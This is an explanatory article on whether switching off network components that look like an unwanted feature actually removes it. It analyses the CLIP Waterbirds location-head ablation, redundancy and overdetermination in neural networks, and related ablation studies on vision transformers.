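# Whether removing components that resemble an unwanted behaviour removes it in redundant neural networks

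## The question and the terms needed to test it

A neural network computes its answers with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training sets by repeated small corrections. After training, the people who run the network may find that it has learned something they do not want. For example, a bird classifier may rely on the scenery behind the bird, or a language model may produce abuse or explain how to do something dangerous. They can retrain the network if they have the data and the money, or they can edit it by finding the parts that seem responsible for the unwanted behaviour and switching them off. The tools for finding those parts come from interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and especially from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network piece by piece.

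Removing components that resemble an unwanted behaviour can fail in two ways. Those components may also do useful work. The network may also produce the behaviour through other components that nobody identified, so that the behaviour survives the edit or returns under slightly different conditions.

In December 2023 two AI safety researchers, Sam Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed about how much this matters in the LessWrong comments under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). Marks wanted to classify statements as true or false using a model that has the answers. If the model represents both "X is true" and "humans believe X", and the two agree on every example that people can label, a classifier trained on those labels could learn to detect either one. Marks thought that a rough understanding of the model's insides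 might be enough to separate them, and as evidence he cited an edit of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that switching off the parts that seemed to deal with location produced a better bird classifier without further training.

Greenblatt had already said that this kind of plan needs a list of suspect parts short enough that removing them all does not harm the model too much, and complete enough to contain most of what matters. Marks asked why the CLIP edit had worked without a thorough explanation. Greenblatt guessed that the bird task was easy enough that "butchering a substantial part of the model is fine". He wrote that removing everything that resembles an undesirable property will not usually be viable. Redundancy (several parts carrying the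 same information) might make such removal harmless in some cases, but he also expected that, under heavy redundancy, a search for parts that look like the target would miss some. He described his confidence as "Not super high" and added that he did not know the CLIP paper or related literature.

If a network holds many copies of a piece of information, whether useful or unwanted, enough of them may survive heavy damage for the network to keep using it. A good test score after an edit could therefore mean that the unwanted feature is gone, or only that it has become too weak to decide the outcome on that test. To tell these apart, one has to know how the editors chose the parts to remove, what the network lost, what remained, and which measurement would have detected any of the feature that was left.

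### Components and ablations

A *component* is any part of a network that one can switch off separately, such as a single neuron (also called a unit), a whole layer, or an attention head. Attention heads are parts of transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models. Each head gathers information from some positions in the input, such as words or image patches, and writes a result at another position.

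*Ablation* means switching a component off by replacing its output with something uninformative, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't regard this as principled unless zero is the component's default value. If a neuron's output is normally around 5, later layers may produce errors because zero is an unusual input, not because they lack the information the neuron carried. Mean-ablation uses the component's average output over a set of examples. This is milder, but it can also produce a state that never occurs in practice. Mueller repeats an example in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so replacing both with their averages puts them at the centre, which they never reach normally. A third method uses the component's output from a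 different input. To test which parts of a language model track grammatical number, researchers can run it on "The manager" but replace one component's output with its output on "The managers", then measure how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

How much an ablation changes a model's output depends on which paths it blocks. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final answer is computed from that sum. A head therefore affects the answer directly, through what it adds, and indirectly, because later layers take the sum as input. The *direct effect* is the first of these alone. The *total effect* is the whole change in the output when someone ablates the component and lets all later parts recompute. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score, and ablating it causes a later head to add an extra 0.8. The direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 0.2.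 Gandelsman and colleagues studied only direct contributions, which they list as a limitation. Ablating only a direct contribution leaves the input to later layers unchanged, so it cannot cause them to compensate, but it also does not stop them from using the unwanted information.

Researchers can choose which components to ablate by their measured effect or by their appearance. In *selection by appearance*, a person or labelling tool inspects what makes a component respond and judges that it represents the unwanted feature. Greenblatt's main objection to Marks's plan concerned this step. He argued that the plan needs components that people can label very specifically without understanding much of the computation, and he saw no reason why the available ways of dividing up a network should provide them.

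Many researchers hoped to get such a division from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations (the numbers passing through it) as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each direction is an *SAE feature*. Nearly all features are at zero on any one input, so zero-ablation is more natural for them than for neurons. People usually name a feature after the inputs on which it is active, but the name can mislead. In the same LessWrong thread, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals from fifty internal quantities, such as furriness and length of tail. An SAE might find a "giraffe" feature in it because giraffes are common in the data, even though the part of the network that does the drawing uses no such feature. Marks accepted the point and reported a partial check. He and his collaborators had trained SAEs on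 Pythia-70m, a small language model, and then again after randomising its weights. Most features from the randomised model responded to more than a tenth of all tokens (words or pieces of words) in no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to one particular token. Regularities in the data are therefore not enough to produce features that look good. The check does not test whether the network uses such a feature in the way its label suggests.

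### Waterbirds

The CLIP edit used a benchmark in which the unwanted feature is known exactly, because the benchmark's makers put it there. A *core feature* is the property that defines the right answer, here the kind of bird. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the right answer in the data but doesn't define it, such as water, which tends to appear with ducks.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two collections of photographs. The birds came from Caltech-UCSD Birds, which gives each bird's species and a pixel-level outline. The team labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards, as "waterbird" and every other species as "landbird". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf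 forest) from the Places collection. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Since those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, there must be about 180 landbirds on water, and the two matching groups make up the remaining 4,550 or so. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would get every image in the two mismatched groups wrong.

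Average accuracy is therefore uninformative here, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and spurious feature the model handles worst. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues used validation and test sets in which, unlike in the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on either background. (These sets contain 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).) They calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of the training set. A standard image network, trained in the ordinary way until it fitted every training image, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so it had presumably learned them as exceptions and still used the background to classify other images.

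Greenblatt guessed that the task is easy. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) lends this some support. It criticises Waterbirds and a similar benchmark of celebrity faces for testing a very simplistic case, with two classes, two groups in each, and a simple spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. The 60% accuracy before the edit shows that the background still often misleads an ordinary network. But it does not settle Greenblatt's claim, which was about how much damage the recognition of the bird can take before a choice between only two answers starts to go wrong.

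### Copies that work together and backups that wait

An ablation test relies on the idea that a component is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Mueller argues that this idea fails in a predictable way when several causes are each sufficient for the outcome. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it.

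Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and any one of them would have been enough. In a network, this would mean that two neurons are both active and either is enough to push a later component close to its maximum output. Removing only one of them barely changes that output, so someone who tests neurons one at a time will measure a negligible effect for each and wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

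In preemption, by contrast, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. The corresponding component in a network is a backup, which adds little while the main component is working and takes over when the main component is removed. In some language models, later components change their output after an ablation in a way that restores part of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair.

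This difference affects how one finds the parts to remove. Mueller argues that a backup is fairly easy to find, because one can ablate the components already found and look again for others that now have an effect. He assumes that ordinary ablation has already revealed the main component, which requires either that the backup compensates for only part of the loss or that one measures the direct effect. Copies that are active together give no such starting point, so one may have to search over sets of components. Among a hundred components there are 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five, too many to test them all. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. He also suggests forcing a component to a high value on an input where it is normally inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears. This can show that a copy is sufficient for the behaviour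 even when removing it has no visible effect.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination, or redundancy, a ubiquitous feature of biological and artificial networks. Mueller, writing some months earlier, also considered redundancy common, noting that networks can be pruned heavily without losing much performance, but he was more careful about overdetermination. He wrote that nobody had yet shown the strict kind in a large language model, where the effect stays the same whether some or all of the copies are active. Usually, several causes of one effect add up, and each makes a measurable difference. The two statements are compatible if the first uses "redundancy" in the broad sense of information present in several places. Even this broad kind of redundancy is a problem for anyone editing a network, as some simple arithmetic will show.

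### An invented example

In a made-up example, a classifier adds up evidence from its attention heads and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. A clearly visible bird supplies 2.0 units of evidence, positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird. The background supplies 2.5 units, positive for water and negative for land. All the background evidence comes through five heads, each of which carries 0.5 units of background evidence and 0.2 units of bird evidence. The remaining 1.0 unit of bird evidence comes through other heads. Ablating a head removes both of its contributions and does not change what the other heads contribute.

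A landbird on water scores −2.0 + 2.5 = +0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it "waterbird". An editor inspects the five heads, recognises two as background heads, and removes them. The remaining heads contribute −1.6 from the bird and +1.5 from the background, for a score of −0.1. The classifier now labels the image correctly, but 60% of the background signal remains.

Now take a landbird that is half hidden by reeds, or photographed from an odd angle, and supplies only 70% of the usual evidence. After the same edit it scores −1.12 + 1.5 = +0.38 and is still a "waterbird". In general, with k heads removed and a bird of strength q (1 for a clear view), a landbird on water scores −q(2.0 − 0.2k) + (2.5 − 0.5k):

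| Heads removed | Bird evidence left | Background evidence left | Clear landbird on water | 70% landbird on water | Clear landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 (wrong) | +1.10 (wrong) | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | +0.2 (wrong) | +0.74 (wrong) | −3.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 | +0.38 (wrong) | −3.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.02 (wrong) | −2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.34 | −1.7 |
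| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.70 | −1.0 |

On a test set of only clear birds, removing two heads would raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100%, and removing the other three would not raise it further. An edit that missed most of the background signal would therefore get the same score as one that removed all of it, although the 70% birds do reveal the difference.

Removing all five heads removes all the background evidence and half the bird evidence. The classifier is still correct on these images, because half the bird evidence is enough when nothing opposes it. Suppose some unrelated detail in the picture raises the score by 1.2. The original classifier would still recognise a landbird on land, with a score of −4.5 + 1.2 = −3.3, but the edited one would misclassify it, with a score of −1.0 + 1.2 = +0.2. This toy network has both of the problems Greenblatt worries about, and an easy benchmark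 would not detect either.

The five heads' contributions add up, so removing any one head shifts the score of a clear landbird on water by 0.3. Two small changes to the set-up would hide these contributions. If a later component capped the background evidence at 1.0, removing any one head would not lower that evidence, because the other four would still supply 1.2. This is overdetermination in Mueller's strict sense. If instead a sixth head contributed nothing in the intact network but supplied 1.5 of background evidence once the other five were gone, removing all five would leave a landbird on water at −1.0 + 1.5 = +0.5, its original score.

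### Redundancy measured in a small network

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) report a case in which removing parts together has more effect than removing them separately. They trained a very small classifier on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They ablated a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which in this network amounts to removing it. They removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time, then in pairs.

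Removing single units had very unequal effects. Without unit 12, overall accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points, and the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points. Without unit 19, it fell by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, although it had classified them correctly after either removal alone. Units 4 and 16 were the pair whose joint removal did the most damage beyond the sum of their separate effects.

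The team interprets this as redundancy, because either unit alone represents the necessary features well enough, and nothing does once both are removed. However, units 12 and 19 are not exact duplicates. Removing unit 12 alone had already lowered accuracy on the digit 6 by about 30 points, so unit 19 could replace it for some sixes but not others. A larger joint effect also doesn't establish redundancy, because an answer changes only when the evidence crosses a threshold. In the invented example, no head reacts to the loss of another and all contributions simply add, yet the answer for a clear landbird on water stays the same when one head is removed and changes when two are. We would therefore expect a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects from true duplicates, but also from units that each contribute a share of a comfortable margin. Distinguishing the two requires looking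 at the scores behind the answers.

Either way, tests on single units underestimated how much the network relied on units 12 and 19 to recognise a six. If recognising sixes had been the unwanted ability, someone who removed only unit 19 would have found the ability largely intact and might have concluded that the unit was not involved.

In language models, the target for removal is often an ability or a body of knowledge. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. One approach starts with *localisation*, which means finding the components or weights that carry the fact, skill or behaviour. Failure is hard to detect because a model that no longer gives an answer may still hold most of the information needed to produce it. Researchers therefore use a *relearning test*, in which they train the edited model briefly and check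 whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

Meyes and colleagues ran a similar experiment on VGG-19, a much larger image network with 1,000 categories. They ablated a quarter of the filters (the components that respond to visual patterns) in one of its two most important layers and then resumed training. After one pass through the training data, accuracy was back to within one percentage point of the original, where an answer counted as right if the true category was among the network's first five guesses. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, the network recovered to within four points. The speed of the recovery suggests that much of the information had survived elsewhere in the network. But one pass covers 1.2 million labelled images, enough to teach a network a good deal that it did not have before, so without a comparison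 network that had never learned the task, it is hard to say how much survived.

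## Removing location heads from CLIP on the Waterbirds images

The CLIP edit that Marks and Greenblatt argued about was a short demonstration in a longer study of how the model builds its representation of an image. Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove by reading automatically generated labels, so this is a clear case of selection by appearance. They published accuracies for all four Waterbirds groups, before and after the edit, for three sizes of model. These figures can be used to check both parts of Greenblatt's guess, that the task is forgiving and that the search would miss some of the target.

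### How the heads add up to an answer

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and training pushes the vectors for an image and its caption to point the same way. CLIP can then classify images without further training. The user writes a description of each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the description whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

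The image network is a transformer. It cuts the picture into patches, represents each patch by a vector, and adds one extra position, the class token, whose final vector becomes the output. The output is the running sum of what all the layers add:

R(I) = e + Σₗ Σₕ cₗₕ(I) + Σₗ mₗ(I)

Here R(I) is the vector for image I, e is the class token's starting value, cₗₕ(I) is what head h in layer l adds, and mₗ(I) is what that layer's MLP adds. The MLP is a block of neurons that follows the heads. Each head's term is a weighted sum over positions in the image, Σᵢ αᵢ V zᵢ, where zᵢ is the content of position i as it reaches the layer, V is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the attention weights αᵢ add up to one.

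Let W and L be the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", scaled to the same length. CLIP answers "waterbird" when the score s(I) = R(I) · (W − L) is positive. The product distributes over the sum, so each head adds cₗₕ(I) · (W − L) to the score. In this respect CLIP resembles the invented classifier with five background heads, but the formula does not divide a real head's contribution into a share from the bird and a share from the background.

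To see which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced groups of them with their averages and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy by between one and just over three percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing those of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. The team therefore studied only the heads in the last four layers (64 heads in ViT-L, the middle-sized model). The earlier layers are still essential, because they compute the late heads' inputs.

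### TEXTSPAN

A head's contribution lies in the same space as the text vectors, so one can compare it with the vector for any sentence. TEXTSPAN, the labelling algorithm, uses this to find sentences that describe how a head's output varies from image to image. It needs a pool of candidates, and for this the team had ChatGPT write 3,498 general descriptions, such as "Picture taken in Cyprus" or "An isosceles triangle". For each head, the algorithm then works as follows:

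1. Record the head's contribution on many images.
2. Take the dot product of every candidate's vector with every contribution, and choose the candidate whose products vary most across the images.
3. Subtract that candidate's direction from all the contributions and from all the other candidates.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's output moves four units up or down depending on whether the picture shows a beach, and one unit depending on whether it is night. TEXTSPAN picks "beach" first and subtracts that direction from the output. This also removes most of "seaside", which points nearly the same way, so "night" comes second although it accounts for far less of the variation. The list therefore ranks separate properties, and a head can have a dominant role and several lesser ones.

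The lists of 60 descriptions per head capture most of what ViT-L uses on ImageNet. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along its 60 descriptions and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. This result supports the 60 descriptions taken together, but it doesn't show that a one-word summary of the first few describes the head well.

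For some heads such a summary seems fair. The first five descriptions for head 11 of layer 21 are all of places, namely the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Other heads respond mainly to colours, letters or the number of objects. But places are common in the published lists. Of the 64 late heads in ViT-L, 23 have a country, city or region in their first five descriptions, though only four have one in all five and nine have just one. The list for head 7 of layer 21, for example, is "A pin", "A thimble", "A bookmark", "Picture taken in Rwanda" and "A pen". The list for head 12 of layer 23 includes polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands. More than a dozen other heads have no named place but do have a setting, such as a city square, a museum or a beach at sunset.

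The team names this as a limitation and suggests three possible reasons. A head may have no coherent role, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a clear role only when taken together.

### The removal and its results

The researchers read the descriptions, assigned every head a role by hand, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads with the role "geolocation" or "image-location". If aₗₕ is a head's average contribution, the new score is

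s′(I) = s(I) − Σ (cₗₕ(I) − aₗₕ) · (W − L),

where the sum runs over the removed heads. For comparison, the team also removed ten random heads, five times over, and reported the best of the five results.

| Model | Worst group, original | Worst group, best of five random removals | Worst group, labelled heads removed | Overall, original | Overall, labelled heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
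| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

All three original models had worst-group accuracy below chance (50%). Removing the location heads raised it by 25.2 percentage points in ViT-L, 11.9 in ViT-B (the smallest model) and 6.1 in ViT-H (the largest), where it remained below 50%.

The reported overall accuracy for ViT-B is inconsistent with its accuracy on each group. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, so overall accuracy must lie between the average for waterbirds and the average for landbirds. Those averages are about 75% and 71% for the original ViT-B, but the reported overall accuracy is 76.7%. After the edit, they are about 81% and 76%, but the reported overall accuracy is 83.8%. The ViT-L and ViT-H figures are consistent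 if about 22% of the test birds are waterbirds. With that share, ViT-B should have gone from about 72% to 77%, so its accuracy still rose, but probably by less than the reported 7.1 points.

Gandelsman and colleagues do not state how many heads they removed, either in the paper or on its project page. The number matters for Greenblatt's guess, which was based on the assumption that the edit had removed a substantial part of the model. They would have removed more than a third of the late heads if they had taken out every ViT-L head with a named place in its first five descriptions, but only about seven heads if they had limited the edit to those whose lists of descriptions were almost entirely places.

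### How much of the background's influence remained

If the background no longer affected the answer, CLIP should classify each kind of bird about as accurately on water as on land. The background gap is the accuracy on a bird's usual background minus the accuracy on its unusual one. Each cell in the table below gives the figure before and after the edit.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Gap | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Gap |
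|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 22.6 → −1.1 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 50.5 → 36.8 |
| ViT-L | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 47.1 → 22.0 |
| ViT-H | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

In ViT-L, the most successful case, accuracy on landbirds was still 22.0 points lower on water than on land. Averaged over the two kinds of bird, the gap between backgrounds fell by about half in every model: from 36.6 to 17.9 points in ViT-B, from 37.0 to 18.2 in ViT-L and from 29.0 to 14.6 in ViT-H. Greenblatt was therefore right that the search would leave some of the target behind, whatever the reason.

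A gap in accuracy only roughly measures the strength of the signal, because an image's classification changes only when its score crosses zero. Gandelsman and colleagues don't publish the scores, but one can estimate each group's average by assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The original ViT-L classified 94.8% of landbirds on land correctly, which puts their average score 1.63 standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) on the landbird side of zero. It classified 47.7% of landbirds on water correctly, which puts their average 0.06 standard deviations on the waterbird side. Changing the background from land to water therefore shifted the average landbird score by about 1.7 standard deviations.

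The same conversion gives the distance between waterbirds and landbirds on a shared background, which measures how well the model tells the birds apart. Dividing the average effect of the background by that of the bird shows which has the larger effect. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy each model would reach if the boundary between the two answers were moved from zero to the best position.

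| Model | Distance between the birds on water | Distance between the birds on land | Background effect divided by bird effect | Worst group with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.97 → 1.05 | 2.11 → 2.48 | 0.85 → 0.38 | 55% → 70% |
| ViT-L | 1.43 → 2.02 | 2.04 → 2.40 | 0.79 → 0.38 | 57% → 75% |
| ViT-H | 1.07 → 1.48 | 1.47 → 1.89 | 0.82 → 0.41 | 55% → 69% |

On this estimate, changing the background moved the score about four fifths as far as changing the bird did before the edit, and about two fifths as far after it. The edit worked about equally well in all three models. Their gains in worst-group accuracy differed greatly, largely because of where the boundary happened to lie. ViT-H leans towards "landbird" whatever the background, and the edit made it lean further, so waterbirds on land gained little. With its boundary at zero, ViT-H would classify only about 53% of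 waterbirds correctly even if the background had no effect.

The replacement value can affect this lean. Replacing a head's output with its average leaves a constant in the score, while replacing it with zero doesn't, so the two methods put the boundary in different places relative to the images. This would change the worst-group accuracy but not the background gap measured in standard deviations. Gandelsman and colleagues refer to mean-ablation in the text but to "zeroing" in a table caption.

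### What the random removals show

The labels carry information about which heads to remove. In each of the three models, removing the labelled heads did better than all five random removals, which is a stricter test than beating their average. If the labels were worthless and the labelled set were the same size as the random sets, this would happen by chance one time in six for a single model and one time in 216 for all three.

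The size of the advantage is much less certain. The labelled sets may not have contained exactly ten heads, and the team doesn't say which layers the random heads came from. If they came from the last four layers of ViT-L, each set of ten would have included three or four of the 23 heads with a named place in their first five descriptions. Random removal would then have partly repeated the labelled removal, and the comparison would understate how much the labels contribute. If the random heads came from all the layers, most of the ten would have had almost no direct effect to remove, and the comparison would overstate the labels' contribution.

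The best random removal raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by ten points, from 47.7% to 57.7%. A shifted decision boundary could explain this gain, since by the estimate above, moving the boundary without removing anything would raise the accuracy to about 57%. The worst group was landbirds on water, so any removal that happened to push every score towards "landbird" would have helped it, and picking the best of five trials favours such accidents. Alternatively, background information may be spread over so many heads that a random sample catches some of it. Group accuracies for the random sets, or at least the average and range of the five results, would help to tell the two explanations apart. A boundary shift explains the labelled removal in ViT-L less well, because both kinds of bird improved on their unusual background and neither lost more than a point on its usual one.

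### Whether the edit damaged bird recognition

Accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H and from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B. An edit that removed only background evidence would also lower accuracy on this group, since the original models classified some of these birds correctly only because of the water behind them. The drop is therefore not necessarily the damage Greenblatt expected.

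Testing how well the model distinguishes the birds on the same background separates the two. By the estimate above, the distance between waterbirds and landbirds grew on both backgrounds in all three models, although only slightly for ViT-B on water. The edit therefore did no net harm to bird recognition on this task, though it may still have removed some evidence about the bird. The heads also respond to differences between one lake and another, which are noise when telling the birds apart, and the distance grows if the edit removes more noise than evidence.

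Greenblatt's suggestion that the task was easy also needs qualifying. The original models classified only about three quarters of the images correctly overall, and ViT-H recognised only 70% of waterbirds even with water behind them. The task may still be easy in the sense he meant. An edit could erase the difference between a gull and a tern without lowering accuracy, because both are waterbirds.

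Gandelsman and colleagues report no other test of the edited models, such as ImageNet accuracy or bird species, so the effect on performance outside this benchmark is unknown. Later work gives some reason to expect some harm. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) uses language models to judge how well the descriptions of each CLIP head fit a single concept, and reports that removing the most consistent heads hurts performance more than removing random ones. Heads with clear labels are the easiest for an editor to select, and they also seem to contribute a lot to the model's performance.

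### Where the remaining influence could come from

The simplest explanation for the remaining gap is that the annotators missed some location heads. The first five descriptions of head 10 in layer 20 of ViT-L are "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view". Someone reading that list would probably not label it a location head, even though half of the Waterbirds test images have an ocean or a lake behind the bird. Head 4 of layer 22 responds mostly to dogs, toddlers and sport, but also to "Serene waterfront scene".

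Background information may also reach the score through heads that are accurately labelled as responding to something other than location. Head 9 of layer 21, for example, responds to colours, and its first listed description is "Photograph with a blue color palette". Photographs of the ocean tend to be bluer than photographs of forest, so a colour head can carry evidence of water without being a location head. Removing every such head would take away colour information that also helps to identify birds.

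Even a complete list of location heads would not have been enough, because the edit left the heads' indirect effects in place. Suppose a head in layer 20 detects a lake. The edit replaces what this head adds to the output, but layers 21 to 23 still receive its original signal, and an animal head in layer 22 may respond more strongly to a duck when the running sum already includes the lake signal. The edit would leave this stronger response in place because it comes from an animal head. The direct contributions of the MLPs and the earlier attention layers also remained. They matter little for ImageNet accuracy, but nobody measured how much background evidence they add on Waterbirds.

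Some heads may not represent the background separately from the bird. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that parts of CLIP encode the association between background and bird on Waterbirds, and that these parts draw on image regions containing both. It also points out that an annotator can't tell from a TEXTSPAN label whether a head encodes the background alone or this association. One possible cause of such mixing is that a head's attention weights add up to one, so a bird that receives more attention leaves less for the background. The background's contribution then depends on which bird is in front of it.

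The ViT-B results fit this idea. After the edit, the model classified waterbirds about equally well on both backgrounds. The difference of 1.1 points is within chance for roughly 640 images on each. Landbirds still had a gap of 36.8 points. If the model added a fixed amount for water to its evidence about the bird, removing that amount would have shrunk both gaps together. But the images could also be responsible. A brown bird may be harder to see against one background than another, which would leave a small gap even in a model that ignored the background.

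Further measurements could distinguish between these explanations. Removing the remaining late heads one at a time and recording the change in the gap would reveal heads that the annotators missed, unless several heads carried the same information. Letting the later layers recompute after each removal would show how much the indirect paths contribute, although those layers might compensate for the loss. One could also train a small classifier to tell water from land using only the edited image vectors. If it succeeded, the vectors would still contain background information, even for images that CLIP now classifies correctly.

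## Image models that spread a feature over many components, and harder benchmarks

Gandelsman and colleagues assigned each late attention head in CLIP a single role before deciding which to remove, and about half of the background's effect remained after their edit. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to five other image transformers and found that single roles describe their components poorly. Many components encode the same feature, and one component may encode several features. In the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, individual components don't respond strongly to any feature, although combinations of components encode features well.

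### Labels and layers outside CLIP

DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned to classify ImageNet pictures from labels. DINO learned from the same pictures without labels, and DINOv2 from a different, larger unlabelled collection. None of them has a text network, so nobody can compare a head's output directly with a sentence. The team therefore trained a separate linear map for each component to convert its contribution into CLIP's space. Together, the converted contributions add up to roughly CLIP's own vector for the same image.

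The resulting labels are informative but unreliable. To check them, Balasubramanian and colleagues described each DeiT component by the ten ImageNet categories along which its output varies most, once using DeiT's own category vectors and once after the conversion to CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% of the descriptions matched exactly, compared with about 1% expected for random picks from 1,000 categories. Near-synonyms counted as misses, but someone who used these labels to choose which components to edit would still often be misled.

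The team then replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with their averages, working backwards from the last layer, and measured ImageNet accuracy. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy soon fell to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced, and MaxViT's accuracy hardly changed when its last four were replaced. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers. Accuracy would also decline gradually if each layer contributed a different part of a large margin, as the pairs of units did in the digit network. Under either explanation, removing a few late layers would not remove the information these models hold about a category.

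### A score instead of a role

Because roles overlap, the team scored every pair of component and feature instead of assigning roles. To score components for "location", they took the CLIP text vectors for seven examples (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh) and turned them into a set of perpendicular directions. Along each direction, they measured the correlation across images between the component's contribution and the whole image vector. The score is the average of these correlations.

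Ranking heads by correlation suits a redundant network, since ten heads that carry the same signal can all score highly. However, correlation ignores the size of a head's effect, so a head that barely changes the output can rank as high as one that changes it a lot.

For Waterbirds, the team chose the ten components in each model that scored highly for location but not for the bird's class, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. The last column of the table shows the background gap, averaged over the two kinds of bird.

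| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Average background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
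| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 17.8 → 12.9 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 12.8 → 9.5 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, by between 1 point (DINOv2) and 24 points (CLIP). The gap fell by about four fifths or more in CLIP and DINO, by about half in DeiT and DINOv2, and by only about a quarter in MaxViT and Swin. The team considered 65 components in each of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 in Swin and 156 in MaxViT, so removing ten took out a much smaller share of the larger models. If dozens of components carry information about the background, we would expect removing only ten to leave more of it behind. But the number of components can't be the whole explanation, because DeiT and DINO have the same architecture and responded quite differently.

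Accuracy on the usual backgrounds fell in every model except Swin, and in CLIP it fell by about ten points. Most of this is probably the withdrawal of the background's help. By the bell-curve estimate used for the earlier CLIP edit, the distance between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background changed by about 5% at most in the five models for which one can calculate it. (DINOv2 started at 100% in one group, which rules out the calculation.)

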